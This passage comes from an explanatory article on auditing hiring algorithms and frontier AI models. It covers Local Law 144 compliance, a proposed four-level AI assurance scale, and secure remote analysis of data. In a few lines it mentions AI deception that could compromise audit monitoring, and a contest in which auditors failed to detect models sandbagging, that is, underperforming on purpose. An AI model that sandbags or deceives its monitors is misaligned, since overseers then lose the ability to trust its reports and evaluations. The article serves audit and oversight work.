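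*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law.

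The city has also done little to find violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, says that the responsible department received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because candidates who never receive a notice are unlikely to know that software screened them.

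### Grading an audit by its access

Readers can't tell from a published impact ratio how much the auditor could see. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies, which tie the strength of a conclusion to the access and time the auditor had. Each level adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
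|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; weights, training data and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
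| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After repeating some of the company's own tests, a level 2 auditor could add that the company had run its tests as described. A level 3 auditor could say that the company had conducted no large training runs in secret, because records of its computing power would have revealed them.

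The scale discourages an auditor who has made a few thousand queries from implying that a whole company is safe. But the proposal bases the added confidence at each level on judgement, not measurement. Access, time and independence also increase together from level to level, so a reader can't tell which matters most. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest, auditors who could retrain the models still misjudged three out of five.

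An auditor's independence may matter as much as its access. AI companies now usually grant access through private contracts, and can influence when an audit takes place, what it covers and what the auditor publishes. Under the proposal, level 3 auditors would have to be funded by someone other than the company they audit. The first two levels, the only ones feasible so far, have no such requirement.

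### Computing on data without taking it away

Companies are more willing to share sensitive data if auditors can't leave with a copy. The oldest way to prevent this is a secure room. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the American government's version, in which approved researchers leave their electronics outside and work at a computer in a guarded building. Staff review the results before releasing them. Similarly, the Dutch human rights institute's staff analysed childcare benefit records on the benefits office's laptops.

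OpenMined, which develops software for privacy, proposes doing this remotely:

1. The owner puts the real data or model on a server, along with a fake version that has the same structure.
2. The auditor downloads the fake version and uses it to write and test the analysis code.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the owner reads it and decides whether to approve it.
4. The server runs the approved code on the real data, and the auditor receives only the answer.

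The auditor uses the fake data only to debug the code, so the data can't distort the answer, unlike the synthetic records in Zaccour and colleagues' simulation.

The method can also combine data from organisations that don't trust one another. Many lenders don't record applicants' race, but a public body might. Both could load their data into the same secure enclave, which is protected hardware that signs a fingerprint of the software it runs. They could check beforehand that the software will match the records, calculate refusal rates by race and release only those rates.

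Researchers who get non-public data under the Digital Services Act may also have to work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says platforms shouldn't restrict which analytical tools researchers use there, unless the regulator's conditions provide for it. Otherwise a platform could grant access to data but allow only tools that can't handle it, such as a spreadsheet program for a billion records.

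Answers to an auditor's questions can leak private data even if the records never leave the server. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 500 applicants the lender refused, and then asks the same about 499 of them. If the answers are 200 and 199, the lender refused the applicant left out of the second question. A reviewer who considers each question separately may approve both. The server can limit the number of questions or add random noise to the answers, though noise can ruin an analysis of a small group.

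Remote analysis also lets the owner control which questions an auditor can ask. A company that has to approve every piece of code can reject an awkward one or take weeks to read it, and it learns what the auditor suspects. A regulator or court could appoint someone else to approve the code, but a researcher who depends on the company's goodwill can't insist on that. Other researchers may be unable to check the published results because they would need the same approval.

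Secure hardware also cannot show that the data are genuine. An enclave can prove that it ran the agreed program on the file it received, but if the lender deleted 1,000 refusals before uploading the file, the program will calculate the wrong rate. As with any log, the auditor needs to check the file against an outside record, such as refusal letters that applicants have donated.
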